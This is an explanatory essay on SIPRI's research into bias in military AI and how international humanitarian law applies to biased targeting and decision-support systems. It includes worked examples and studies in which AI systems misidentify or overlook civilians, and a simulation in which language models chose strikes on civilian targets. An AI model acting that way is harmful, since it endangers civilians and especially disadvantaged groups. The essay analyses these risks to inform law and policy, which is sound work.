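# SIPRI's research on bias in military artificial intelligence

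## What did SIPRI study, and what does it mean by bias?

Bias in military artificial intelligence (AI) is roughly the tendency of some military software to work worse or more dangerously for some groups of people than for others. A program that helps soldiers find targets might recognise light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones because its training pictures showed few dark-skinned civilians. Researchers have documented similar failures in civilian software, notably in face recognition and hiring. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict, armaments and disarmament since 1966, has examined what such failures would mean in war. It has also examined what international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed conflicts may be fought, requires states to do about them.

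### Two texts and a workshop

SIPRI published this research in two parts. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun (December 2024), is a short background paper for diplomats, meant as a common reference on what bias is, where it comes from and whom it could hurt. It discusses the law only briefly. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, by Bruun and Marta Bo (August 2025), provides the full legal analysis.

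Between the two, on 3–4 February 2025, SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm. According to SIPRI's notice, participants included people from the International Committee of the Red Cross, governments, and the companies Palantir and OpenAI.

The German Federal Foreign Office paid for both texts and for the workshop. Germany also co-sponsored a 2024 working paper on bias, discussed below, and its UN mission co-hosted an event on the subject with SIPRI in October 2025. SIPRI's definition of bias is close to the concern that Germany and its co-sponsors had already raised, but Germany's involvement is no reason to distrust the research.

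For the first text, Blanchard and Bruun reviewed the literature and consulted experts from universities, civil society, governments and industry. They cite three interviews from August 2024 in their footnotes, with a researcher on algorithmic bias, a software engineer and a government specialist in AI ethics. For the second, Bruun and Bo also reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and invited 15 experts to the workshop. The participants worked through hypothetical cases involving attacks on people, attacks on objects, and software that helps estimate how many civilians an attack would injure.

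Neither pair of authors tested a system, measured error rates or examined military data. The two texts can therefore show how bias might arise and which legal duties would apply, but not how often it occurs in any army's software. SIPRI held the workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Bruun and Bo write that "most of the consulted experts" favoured some restriction, but they give no count, and a reader cannot tell whether the dissenters were, for example, the people who build these systems.

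### Weapons, advisers and learned rules

The 2025 report covers two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One of the workshop's examples was a loitering munition, which circles over an area until its sensors detect a target. A decision support system (DSS) is software that analyses information and advises the people who make targeting decisions. It might identify a building as a possible command post, or estimate how many civilians are nearby. An AWS can strike on the basis of a wrong classification without anyone intervening, whereas a person has to act on a DSS's bad advice before it leads to a strike.

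Both can run on hand-written rules, but Blanchard and Bruun concentrate on statistical learning, the approach behind most current AI. To make a program that can tell a tank from a tractor, programmers give it many examples instead of writing the rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are right often enough. In supervised learning, the examples are labelled "tank" or "tractor". In unsupervised learning, the program groups unlabelled examples by whatever regularities it finds. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different actions and is adjusted to favour those that score well.

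In all three, the result is a statistical correlation, such as an object's resemblance to past examples of tanks. The rule is only as good as the examples and the scoring, and it may rest on a feature that no developer noticed. A system can therefore disfavour a group of people even if none of its code mentions them.

### Two accounts of bias

People who write about AI use "bias" in two ways. Blanchard and Bruun call one the neutral account, in which bias is any skew towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. A self-driving car trained on data from London will drive better in London, which is a bias but hardly an objectionable one. In Bruun and Bo's military example, a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank, as its users want. On this account, people have to judge whether each bias helps or harms.

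On the value-laden account, bias is bad by definition. A biased system treats certain groups of people unfairly, often along lines of gender, age or ethnicity. The unfairness is also systemic, meaning that it reflects existing social inequities rather than an isolated technical error.

Blanchard and Bruun attribute the split to different motives. Writers who use the neutral account mostly want reliable systems that perform well, while those who use the value-laden one mostly have moral and political concerns, which arose from discriminatory software in fields such as healthcare and law enforcement.

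The two motives often lead to the same repair, but not always. A sensor that detects 99 per cent of people on foot but no wheelchair users, who are one in every hundred people, still has an overall detection rate of about 98 per cent. An engineer who cares about average performance may reasonably decide that the last two percentage points are not worth the money, while someone who cares about fairness will object to leaving wheelchair users undetected.

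### The quarrel over the word

In 2021 states were having a similar disagreement in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva, which discusses autonomous weapons under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) describes a draft text that named "social biases, including gender and racial bias" as a consideration. Some states and campaign groups welcomed the phrase. Others opposed it, partly because they said more research was needed to establish whether AI systems are biased at all.

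By March 2024 the argument had moved on to what "bias" meant. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of war studies at the University of Southern Denmark, wrote a week after that month's session that she thought it was the GGE's most substantive discussion of bias so far (Bode (2024), *Falling under the radar*). The exchange that SIPRI cites was brief, though. According to the speaker log in the UN's *2024 Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), it took place within the last half-hour of the afternoon of 6 March, with the United States speaking twice, South Korea once and Austria last of the delegations.

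Blanchard and Bruun cite the United States, Austria and South Korea when describing a dispute over whether bias is wanted or unwanted, intended or unintended. The endnotes of the 2025 report list the United States among those who define bias neutrally, so that it can be deliberate and militarily justified, and Austria among those who consider bias inherently undesirable. South Korea is in neither list, so its position is less clear.

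Campaigners saw the American position as an evasion. Acheson (2024), in *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, praised the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, for challenging US attempts to "erroneously qualify notions like bias and discrimination". (Ray Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.)

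If "bias" means any skew, a duty to eliminate all of it would outlaw target recognition, because a system built to find tanks has to favour tanks. But if states promise only to reduce "unintended bias", the promise doesn't cover skew that a military chose on purpose.

The same 2024 session received a working paper, "Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists six sponsors: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. SIPRI names nine, adding Austria, Belgium and Uruguay. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts ten. More states probably signed on after the first version.

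The sponsors used the value-laden sense of bias. They pointed to the growing record of gender and racial bias in AI and warned that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". Blanchard and Bruun quote this phrase, which also appears in a 2021 article in The Global Observatory. The overlap suggests that the sponsors drew directly on the civilian literature. Bruun and Bo also cite the paper for the point that bias can make the assessments behind an attack inaccurate, so a state that wants to obey IHL has to consider bias.

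### SIPRI's two definitions

Blanchard and Bruun observe that the states raising the issue seem to share one worry, that military AI will treat people unfairly because of their race, gender or class. They base their definition of bias on this worry and do not try to settle which account is correct.

Blanchard and Bruun's reading fits most of their examples well, but it fits the United States less well. They quote a Pentagon directive that commits the department to "minimize unintended bias" and emphasises "equitable" use. "Equitable" suggests a concern with fairness, but "unintended bias" is just what someone would write if they thought intended bias was acceptable, which is consistent with the neutral account. States may share the worry about bias less than Blanchard and Bruun suppose.

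SIPRI's 2024 definition of bias has three parts: the system's performance is systemically skewed, the skew leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours", and those behaviours depend on social characteristics. The paper's conclusion gives ethnicity, gender, ability, age, class and religion as examples of these characteristics. The definition applies whether or not the bias is intentional, so it would cover a system that an army built to treat one ethnic group as suspect, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

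The definition's emphasis on performance leaves a gap. Blanchard and Bruun point out that prejudice can shape which systems a military develops and whom it uses them against. If a camera network recognises everyone equally well but its owners install it only in one minority's neighbourhoods, the unfairness lies wholly in the deployment, which the definition does not obviously cover.

The 2025 version defines bias as a system being "unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups" in a way that is systemic and unfair. It replaces "unjustifiably" with "unfair" and drops the list of social characteristics, although Bruun and Bo add that such bias is usually related to demographics. The important change is the addition of "unintentionally", which appears in the report's executive summary and chapter on bias but is missing from the otherwise identical definition in the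 introduction.

Bruun and Bo explain that they are following the concern states have expressed, and states do mostly talk about unintended bias. This focus is a sensible way to keep diplomats engaged, but it describes the danger incompletely. At SIPRI's own event in New York, Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, called the report helpful but warned that a machine's bias might "not be a mistake at all", because someone could program a weapon to target people who bear certain markers. Acheson cited the precedent of the American "signature strike", a drone attack on people whose observed behaviour fits a pattern, without substantial intelligence on who they are. Future weapons could have such patterns in their code.

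Omitting intentional bias matters because a good deal of profiling is neither clearly intentional nor clearly unintentional. Suppose a developer enters "man of fighting age" as one sign of an enemy fighter, and farmers are killed as a result. The developer meant to include that criterion and the commander meant to kill fighters, but neither meant to kill farmers, so it is unclear whether the bias was unintentional. The omission matters less for clearly intentional cases, which are less puzzling. A state that knowingly directs attacks at civilians because of their ethnicity breaks the law with or without AI.

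The definition does not specify whose intention counts, or whether the choice or the harm must be unintended. Bruun and Bo seem to mean the harm, since in their legal chapter they discuss targeting criteria that reflect stereotypes "consciously or unconsciously". Read that way, the definition covers the farmers but not the commander who wants the skew.

Bode avoids the difficulty by defining algorithmic bias as the application of an algorithm that compounds existing inequities, such as those of race, gender or disability. Intent is irrelevant under this definition, but a skew counts as bias only if it builds on an existing inequity.

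The word "unfair" is ambiguous, because a system can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose a town has 1,000 men, of whom 100 fight for an armed group, and 1,000 women, of whom 5 do. A DSS finds 80 per cent of the fighters of each sex, and half of the people it flags in each group are fighters. It therefore flags 160 men and 8 women, and a flag is equally reliable for both. But it wrongly flags 80 of the 900 civilian men, about 9 per cent, and only 4 of the 995 civilian women, or 0.4 per cent.

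The developers might instead keep the risk to civilians at 2 per cent for both sexes while still finding four fifths of the fighters. A flag would then be wrong less than one time in five for men and about five times in six for women. As long as the system makes mistakes and men fight more often than women, the developers cannot make the detection rate, the reliability of a flag and the risk to civilians all equal for both sexes.

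People will disagree about which of the two systems is unfair. One person will say that the first merely reflects who does the fighting, while another will say that a civilian man has done nothing to deserve a risk twenty-two times as high as his sister's. Settling the disagreement requires a standard for when a difference in treatment is justified, and neither SIPRI text supplies one as part of its definition. The 2024 wording at least shows that a standard is needed, because it includes the word "unjustifiably". Bruun and Bo borrow a test from human rights law that depends on whether a difference has an "objective and reasonable justification", but they attach it to a legal prohibition whose application to targeting is disputed.

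Bruun and Bo's 2025 report also has a narrower scope than Blanchard and Bruun's 2024 paper. The 2024 paper covers surveillance, intelligence work and aid distribution as well as attacks, while the 2025 report covers only AWS and the DSS used for targeting. Relief software that overlooks villages with few mobile phones is therefore a case of bias in the 2024 paper, whereas phone records matter in the 2025 report only when a targeting system uses them to work out who is present or who is a fighter.

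## How does bias get into a military system, and whom does it harm?

SIPRI traces bias to three sources: the society that the training data describe, the choices developers make, and the conditions in which soldiers use the system. Blanchard and Bruun cite a 1996 article on bias in computer systems for this division. They regard society as the ultimate source, since developers and users bring its prejudices into how they build and use a system.

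### Bias in society

Social bias mostly enters through training data that contain too few examples of some groups of people or too many of others. If every protected building in the data has Western architecture, the software may not recognise a local place of worship. Software that estimates injuries may use the male body as its standard and misjudge a weapon's effects on everyone else. Bruun and Bo write in SIPRI's 2025 report that if the media publish more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a system trained on pictures from the internet may classify black people as threats more readily.

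More varied data would help in these cases, but accurate data can also record an unfair history. Suppose two valleys each hide ten militant cells, and an army watches one valley three times as closely as the other. It finds six cells there and two in the other valley. All eight records are true, yet a program trained on them will rate the first valley as three times as dangerous. If the army then sends its drones to the first valley, next year's records will seem to confirm the rating. Blanchard and Bruun warn of this problem in data on terrorist cells from places that security forces have watched disproportionately. Deleting ethnicity or religion from the records may not solve it, because the program can use other details that correlate with them, such as a home district.

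### Bias in data processing and algorithm development

Developers add assumptions of their own. A labeller who marks every group of armed young men in the training footage as hostile passes that judgement on to the program. Developers also choose the training objective, which sets how heavily training penalises each kind of mistake. If the penalty for missing a fighter is ten times the penalty for flagging a civilian, the program will flag more civilians, mainly those who resemble fighters in the data.

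Both SIPRI texts focus most on proxy indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things that cannot be measured directly. A postcode can be a proxy for income, for example, or raised arms for surrender. No sensor can detect membership of an armed group, so where fighters wear no uniform, a targeting system has to use proxies such as how people move, whom they call and what they carry. A proxy introduces bias when it is also common among a particular group of civilians, or when the proxy is itself age, sex or ethnicity.

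Armies used proxies long before they had machine learning. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on counterinsurgency and drone warfare in which soldiers assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Software can make this worse because it may find correlations in the proxies that its designers never intended, and can apply them to a whole population at once.

### Bias in use

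A system can pass its tests and become biased later. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-perception tool that developers trained on rural data and soldiers then use in a city. They call this transfer-context bias, a mismatch between the settings of training and use.

War can also change the population while the system stays in the same place, a problem known as data drift. Bruun and Bo's main example in SIPRI's 2025 report is disability, which they say rises from around 16 per cent of people in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in conflict, citing a 2024 article by Dvaladze and colleagues. If a detector missed 5 per cent of people without disabilities and 25 per cent of people with them, it would miss 8.2 per cent of the population at the peacetime level and 11 per cent at the wartime level. People with disabilities would go from about half of those missed to about two thirds,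 with no change to the software. The real effect would probably be smaller, since many disabilities don't change how a person looks to a camera.

Some systems keep learning from their users. If an analyst approves suggested targets more readily when they come from one neighbourhood, and the system treats approval as success, it will suggest more targets from that neighbourhood.

SIPRI also discusses automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This is a fault in the user and doesn't skew the software, but it matters because it leads users to accept the software's errors.

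### Two paths to harm

Bruun and Bo reduce the danger in targeting to two paths, which they call misidentification and failure to identify.

In a misidentification, the system classifies a protected person or object as a lawful target. SIPRI's standard example is a system trained to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy, which may then flag men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. People with disabilities face a similar risk if the training data contain little about how they behave. A deaf man who does not respond to a warning, or someone with a psychosocial impairment who shouts, may be classified as hostile. Buildings can be misidentified too. Workshop participants considered a loitering munition that searched for temporary command centres, and worried that it might mistake a religious gathering around a house for military activity.

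A failure to identify occurs when the system does not detect protected people or objects that are present. A detector trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs may overlook them. A system that uses phone activity as a proxy for civilian presence may count a crowded building as empty if the families inside have no phones. Whoever plans an attack there will then underestimate the civilian casualties.

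Bias can enter by both paths when a system has to recognize surrender. The workshop discussed a munition that was supposed to hold its fire when it detected arms raised above the head. But people surrender in different ways in different places, and records of surrender are rare, so the training data may contain few examples. If the munition fails to recognize an unfamiliar gesture, it continues to treat the person as a target.

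Systems can also miss fighters. A weapon trained only on pictures of male combatants might overlook female ones. Bruun and Bo do not pursue this problem because they see no humanitarian risk in it. That is reasonable for a single attack, but the same skew makes men more likely than women to be suspected.

### A worked example with prepaid phones

In an August 2025 post for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bruun and Bo describe a system programmed to treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, in a place where migrant workers also use them heavily. They give no numbers, so the following example uses an invented district.

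| Group | People | Share using prepaid phones | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 80 per cent | 80 |
| Migrant workers | 900 | 70 per cent | 630 |
| Other civilians | 9,000 | 5 per cent | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,160 |

The proxy carries some information about who is a fighter. Fighters are 1 per cent of the district and 6.9 per cent of the people flagged, so a flagged person is about seven times as likely to be a fighter as someone picked at random. But 1,080 of the 1,160 people flagged are civilians, and 58 per cent of those civilians are migrant workers, who make up only 9 per cent of the district's civilians. A migrant worker is fourteen times as likely to be flagged as another civilian, even though nobody entered nationality or ethnicity into the system.

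A real system would probably not rely on phones alone, so suppose the developers add travel at night as a second condition. Of the people already flagged, 80 per cent of the fighters travel at night, as do half of the migrant workers, many of whom do shift work, and 10 per cent of the other civilians. The system now flags 64 fighters, 315 migrant workers and 45 others. It has improved by the usual measures, because 15 per cent of the people flagged are fighters and the number of civilians flagged has fallen by two thirds. Yet migrant workers are now 88 per cent of those civilians. If the same group tends to show each new sign, better evidence can reduce the total harm while making it more unequal.

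### Direct and indirect harm

What happens to the 1,080 civilians depends on the kind of system that flagged them. Blanchard and Bruun compared two kinds in SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, in June 2025. They call the risk direct with an autonomous weapon system, and indirect with a decision support system because somebody still has to act on its output.

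The risk from a decision support system (DSS) is indirect but can still be large. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) operates only while an attack is under way, but a DSS can affect much earlier decisions, such as whom analysts examine and who goes on a target list. It may also suggest targets faster than people can check them. According to SIPRI's comparison of the two, speed and automation bias can together reduce the operator to passively approving recommendations. The DSS then effectively works as an AWS.

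Some existing military systems already blur the distinction between human and automated decisions to attack. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it without a person's decision. SIPRI also discusses Habsora, a system that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets. People formally authorise each strike, but the system is reportedly designed to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

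A human reviewer is also more likely to notice when the software misidentifies someone than when it fails to identify them. An analyst who sees a flagged man on a screen can ask whether he is a hunter, but has no prompt to look for a woman in a wheelchair whom the software never displayed. This may be why Bruun and Bo consider failure to identify a particularly acute risk with a decision support system (DSS), even though a person reviews its output.

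### Surveillance and aid

Outside targeting, the 2024 paper focuses mainly on the risks of bias in surveillance and aid. If data from earlier conflicts link an ethnic or religious group with insurgency, intelligence software may direct more surveillance at that group. Its members lose privacy, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that an army might even act pre-emptively on an unverified probability.

Relief software can make the opposite mistake and overlook people. If it ranks places by social media or phone use, aid may reach people without phones late or not at all. Phone data can therefore harm people who have no phone as well as those who use the wrong kind.

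### What researchers have measured

SIPRI's account of how bias could arise is plausible, but its evidence comes mostly from outside military AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite civilian cases, including recruitment software that rejected qualified women and Buolamwini and Gebru's influential "Gender Shades" (2018). "Gender Shades" tested commercial programs of the time that classified a person's gender from a photograph of the face, which is a very different task from finding a person in drone footage. The military precedents concern human decisions, and the workshop cases were hypothetical. Fisher (2024), in *Biased artificial intelligence systems and their implications in war scenarios*, also argues from civilian examples.

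Research on self-driving cars comes closer to the military case, because their software also has to find people in cluttered scenes. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023; journal version 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and labelled the people in them by gender, age and skin tone. On average, the share of children the detectors missed was 20.14 per cent higher than the share of adults. The gap was only 1.19 per cent between men and women and 0.44 per cent between dark-skinned and light-skinned people, although at night the detectors missed significantly more women than men.

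Diplomats mostly talk about race and gender, but these results show the clearest disadvantage for children, so the discussion should give more attention to age. A civilian count based on such a detector would tend to leave children out. The finding on skin tone is less secure because Li and colleagues could measure it in only one of their four datasets. The three European datasets contained too few dark-skinned people, an example of the data gap that SIPRI describes. Li and colleagues also excluded people who appeared very small or were heavily hidden, as people often would be in images from an aircraft.

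These detectors are much worse at detecting people who are partly hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. At one common confidence setting, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher for people with a hidden hip, knee or ankle than for people with that joint visible. The gap was 12.2 points for a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist. The most accurate detector also had the smallest gaps, so in this case accuracy and fairness improved together.

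This result may not apply to people in wheelchairs, even though the chair may partly hide their legs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test wheelchair users as a group. They also found that detectors did better with bent knees or parted legs than with legs held straight together, so sitting could make a person easier or harder to detect.

SIPRI's wheelchair example still lacks a measured error rate, but there is good evidence for the gap in the data behind it. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, found that widely used street datasets label pedestrians without distinguishing those who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. To fill this gap, they made a dataset of more than 28,000 images, with graduate students playing the users. They trained seven detectors on it before testing them, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary detector would miss a real wheelchair user.

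Skin tone seems to matter more in face detection. According to *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), earlier studies have consistently found that dark-skinned people are at a disadvantage, but have conflicting results on whether men or women are. *VIGNETTE* (2025) tested three models that describe whole pictures and found that they were generally more accurate about socially dominant groups. They did badly with Sikhs, even when a turban was visible, and with some disabled people, but also with Germans, Greeks and the clean-shaven.

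The nearest civilian parallel to military software that gives advice is emergency dispatch. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models in English and Mandarin, collecting 19,800 outputs on scenarios with cues about religious appearance, gender or race. Bias appeared when the severity of a call was ambiguous and largely disappeared when the content made the priority clear. It was largest for religious appearance, though in several scenarios the effect ran against the expected stereotype. This fits a warning from some of SIPRI's experts that targeting is more vulnerable to bias the more it depends on interpreting behaviour. Judging whether a man with a rifle at a wedding is a threat takes more interpretation than identifying a tank.

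No public test of a fielded military system for differences between groups has turned up in the research literature. Armies may have run such tests and kept the results secret. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These were ordinary public models that newer ones have since overtaken, but the United States had cleared GPT-4o for classified use, and Scale AI had adapted a Llama model for military planning.

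Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each model, and changed only the region: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The models averaged between 0.9 and 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, with no significant difference between regions. Strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power stations, did vary by region. Gemini, for instance, chose 1.82 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

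This is weak evidence of bias against people, since a region is not an ethnic group and the models may have been responding to geography. It is also weak evidence that bias is absent, because ten runs per model in each region are too few to rule out a moderate difference in civilian strikes. Drinkall also warns that the set-up may have encouraged aggression, because half of the 30 available actions were strikes.

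## What does humanitarian law require of states?

Bruun and Bo begin their legal analysis in SIPRI's 2025 report by noting that no treaty or customary rule of international humanitarian law (IHL) mentions bias. But they point out that the central rules of IHL require armies to distinguish between groups of people. Soldiers have to tell fighters from civilians, and fighters who are still fighting from those who have surrendered. A biased system makes these distinctions less accurately for some groups than for others, and the legal question is when that makes an attack, or the preparation for one, unlawful.

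The most important rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but its basic rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are also customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

### Distinction and surrender

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 protects combatants who have surrendered or who are defenceless because of wounds or illness.

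The workshop's loitering munition recognises only raised arms as surrender, but Article 41 protects anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as out of the fight. An army therefore cannot excuse a strike on a soldier who surrendered differently simply by showing that nobody had trained the munition to recognise that gesture. Bruun and Bo report broad agreement among the participants that a weapon unable to recognise culturally specific ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used to attack people.

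Better training data would solve only part of this problem. States have never agreed on a single sign of surrender, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A developer who labels pictures of white flags therefore has to take a side in a legal disagreement. Other protected people, such as unconscious soldiers, make no gesture.

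The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that using them in swarms could amount to a denial of quarter, meaning fighting so as to leave no survivors, which Article 40 prohibits. The ICRC repeated the warning about quarter in an August working paper (ICRC 2026).

Some lawyers disagree that a person has to make these judgements. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, an article in *International Law Studies*, concludes that the law does not currently require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. Even if that is right, attacks with the munition must still spare people who surrender, including those who do so with gestures its developers did not know.

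### Buildings and target profiles

A building is a military objective under Article 52 only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Some objects, such as weapons depots, meet the first condition by their nature, while others meet it only through their use, such as a house that officers have taken over as a command centre.

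Workshop participants compared munitions that search for each kind of building. They thought searching for command centres was riskier because the system had to interpret people's movements as well as the building's appearance, and so might mistake worshippers for soldiers. A house's status can also change between launch and strike. The ICRC holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is difficult if officers use a house in the morning and worshippers in the evening.

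Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a house or place of worship is civilian. Software gives only a probability, and Bruun and Bo leave open how much certainty the law requires. Bias makes the question harder. A score of 90 per cent might be right nine times in ten in the city where developers tested the system, but only half the time in a district whose religious customs were missing from the data. A high score therefore can't rule out doubt unless someone knows how reliable it is in that district.

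Experts also disagree about how specific a target profile (the set of features that a system treats as marking a target) has to be. Some of those whom SIPRI consulted thought that broad profiles could not satisfy the need to assess each person or object in context. Others thought that IHL leaves armies wide discretion. The dispute is partly an old one. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) explains that states agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but that these weapons amplify long-standing differences over what the law means.

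An ICRC example supports the stricter view, though it does not show that every general profile is unlawful. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy takes a direct part in hostilities, whereas one who steals them for personal gain does not. The two may look identical to a sensor, but a human sentry would also struggle to tell them apart.

Bruun and Bo take a middle position. In their view, an army's discretion does not allow it to use an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors. Of the people flagged by the prepaid-phone rule described earlier, 93 per cent were civilians, so the rule would surely fail this test if an army used it alone to choose whom to attack. The test gives less guidance about a profile that is usually right but whose errors mostly affect one minority.

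### Proportionality and the missing civilians

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Workshop participants considered a decision support system that estimated how many civilians were near a target and recommended a weapon based on its radius, angle and payload. Bias in such a system could distort the commander's judgement.

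Suppose 40 civilians are near an ammunition store, and half of them have phones. The system detects 90 per cent of those with phones and 20 per cent of those without. It therefore reports 22 civilians, 18 with phones and 4 without. It misses the other 18, 16 of whom have no phone.

If the planned bomb would kill or injure half the people nearby, the commander expects 11 casualties when the correct figure is 20. IHL doesn't specify how many civilian casualties a given amount of ammunition justifies, but a commander could reasonably consider 11 acceptable and 20 excessive. The commander would then order an attack that they would have rejected with an accurate count.

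The error can also undermine an attempt to protect civilians. Suppose the people with phones are all east of the store and the people without are all west of it. A smaller, angled weapon would hit half the people on one side and nobody on the other. By the system's figures, striking towards the west instead of the east cuts the expected casualties from 9 to 2. In reality, the expected number stays at 10, and all the casualties would be people without phones.

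To correct a biased count, a commander has to know the system's error for each group and roughly who lives in the area. The average error is not enough. The system detects 55 per cent of these 40 people, so dividing its count of 22 by 0.55 would give the true figure. But in a camp of 40 people without phones, the system would count 8, and the same correction would give about 15.

None of this automatically makes the attack on the store unlawful. Article 51(5)(b) concerns the harm an attacker should expect beforehand, so the attack could be lawful even if it injures 20 people, or unlawful even if everyone escapes. Bruun and Bo conclude that legality largely depends on whether someone could or should have foreseen the bias. A commander with no reason to doubt the figure of 22 may have judged reasonably. A commander who had seen test results showing the gap, or who knew that refugees in the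 area rarely had phones, would not have that excuse.

Ignorance does not exempt a commander from the rule. The ICRC holds that commanders must use information from all reasonably available sources and do everything feasible to obtain what they need for a meaningful assessment. Dorsey (2025) similarly argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that an army must fulfil all its duties of care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. In the example, checking drone footage of the western side might have revealed the missing people.

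Bruun and Bo do not settle whose foresight counts if, for example, the procurement office knew about the detection gap and never told the commander. In an earlier SIPRI report (2022), Bo, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin describe state responsibility as collective, since many officials carry out a state's duties at different stages. On that view, the state could be responsible for a failure of care even if the commander judged reasonably on the information available.

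### Negligence and the duty of precautions

Bruun and Bo's main legal argument rests on Article 57, which requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel the attack.

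These duties concern the steps an army takes, so it can breach Article 57 through negligence even if no one intends to harm civilians. Bias is a well-known weakness of AI systems, so an army that never checks for it will struggle to argue that the resulting errors were unforeseeable. In their post for the Red Cross blog, Bruun and Bo conclude that addressing bias may be a legal obligation and not just good practice.

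The argument is persuasive, though it depends on the wording of Article 57. As SIPRI's 2022 report explains, the general law of state responsibility does not itself require fault, and whether a breach requires it depends on the particular rule. Article 57's phrase "everything feasible" sets a standard of conduct without referring to intent. The duty is limited, because "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An army under fire can plausibly say that it had no time to check how well its software detected wheelchair users, but not if it spent three years buying the software.

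Bruun and Bo sometimes claim more than their argument supports. For example, they write that leaving some population groups out of a decision support system's data "would demonstrate" a failure of precaution. The omission would be strong evidence of a failure, but an army that knew about the gap and sent observers to count the people left out might still have done everything feasible.

Human review can also fall short of verification. Acheson cites investigative reporting on Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. According to that reporting, reviewers only confirmed that the target was male, which one source said took about 20 seconds. Such a check would not catch men whom the system had wrongly flagged.

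### Does the duty reach back to design?

Some of the most useful precautions against bias have to be taken years before an attack, when developers collect data and choose proxies. Yet the duty to verify targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a contractor who labels photographs does neither. Bruun and Bo argue that precautions extend throughout the planning of operations and "arguably" include due diligence during design. Due diligence is a standard of care for judging whether a state has done enough. They suggest that relying only on data from Western media could fall below this standard, but acknowledge that experts dispute how much it requires.

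Other rules provide firmer support. Article 1 of each Geneva Convention requires states to ensure respect for IHL, and SIPRI's 2022 report identifies supporting duties that also apply in peacetime. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can hardly determine this without knowing how often a munition fails to recognize unfamiliar forms of surrender.

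Article 36 is less useful for DSS, because it is unclear whether software that only gives advice counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. This gap matters because Bruun and Bo consider DSS especially prone to overlooking civilians. But whatever the law requires of developers, a state that gives its commanders an untested DSS makes it harder for them to meet their duties under Article 57.

### Which rule does a bad recommendation break?

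Bruun and Bo are inconsistent about which rule someone breaks by acting on a biased recommendation and attacking a civilian. When discussing verification, they write that users breach the duty of precautions "rather than" the principle of distinction if they neither consider bias nor check the target further. But the same chapter's summary and the report's main findings both list distinction among the rules that over-reliance on a decision support system could violate.

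The difference could decide whether anyone faces prosecution. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes intentionally attacking civilians a war crime, but does not list a mere failure to take precautions as one.

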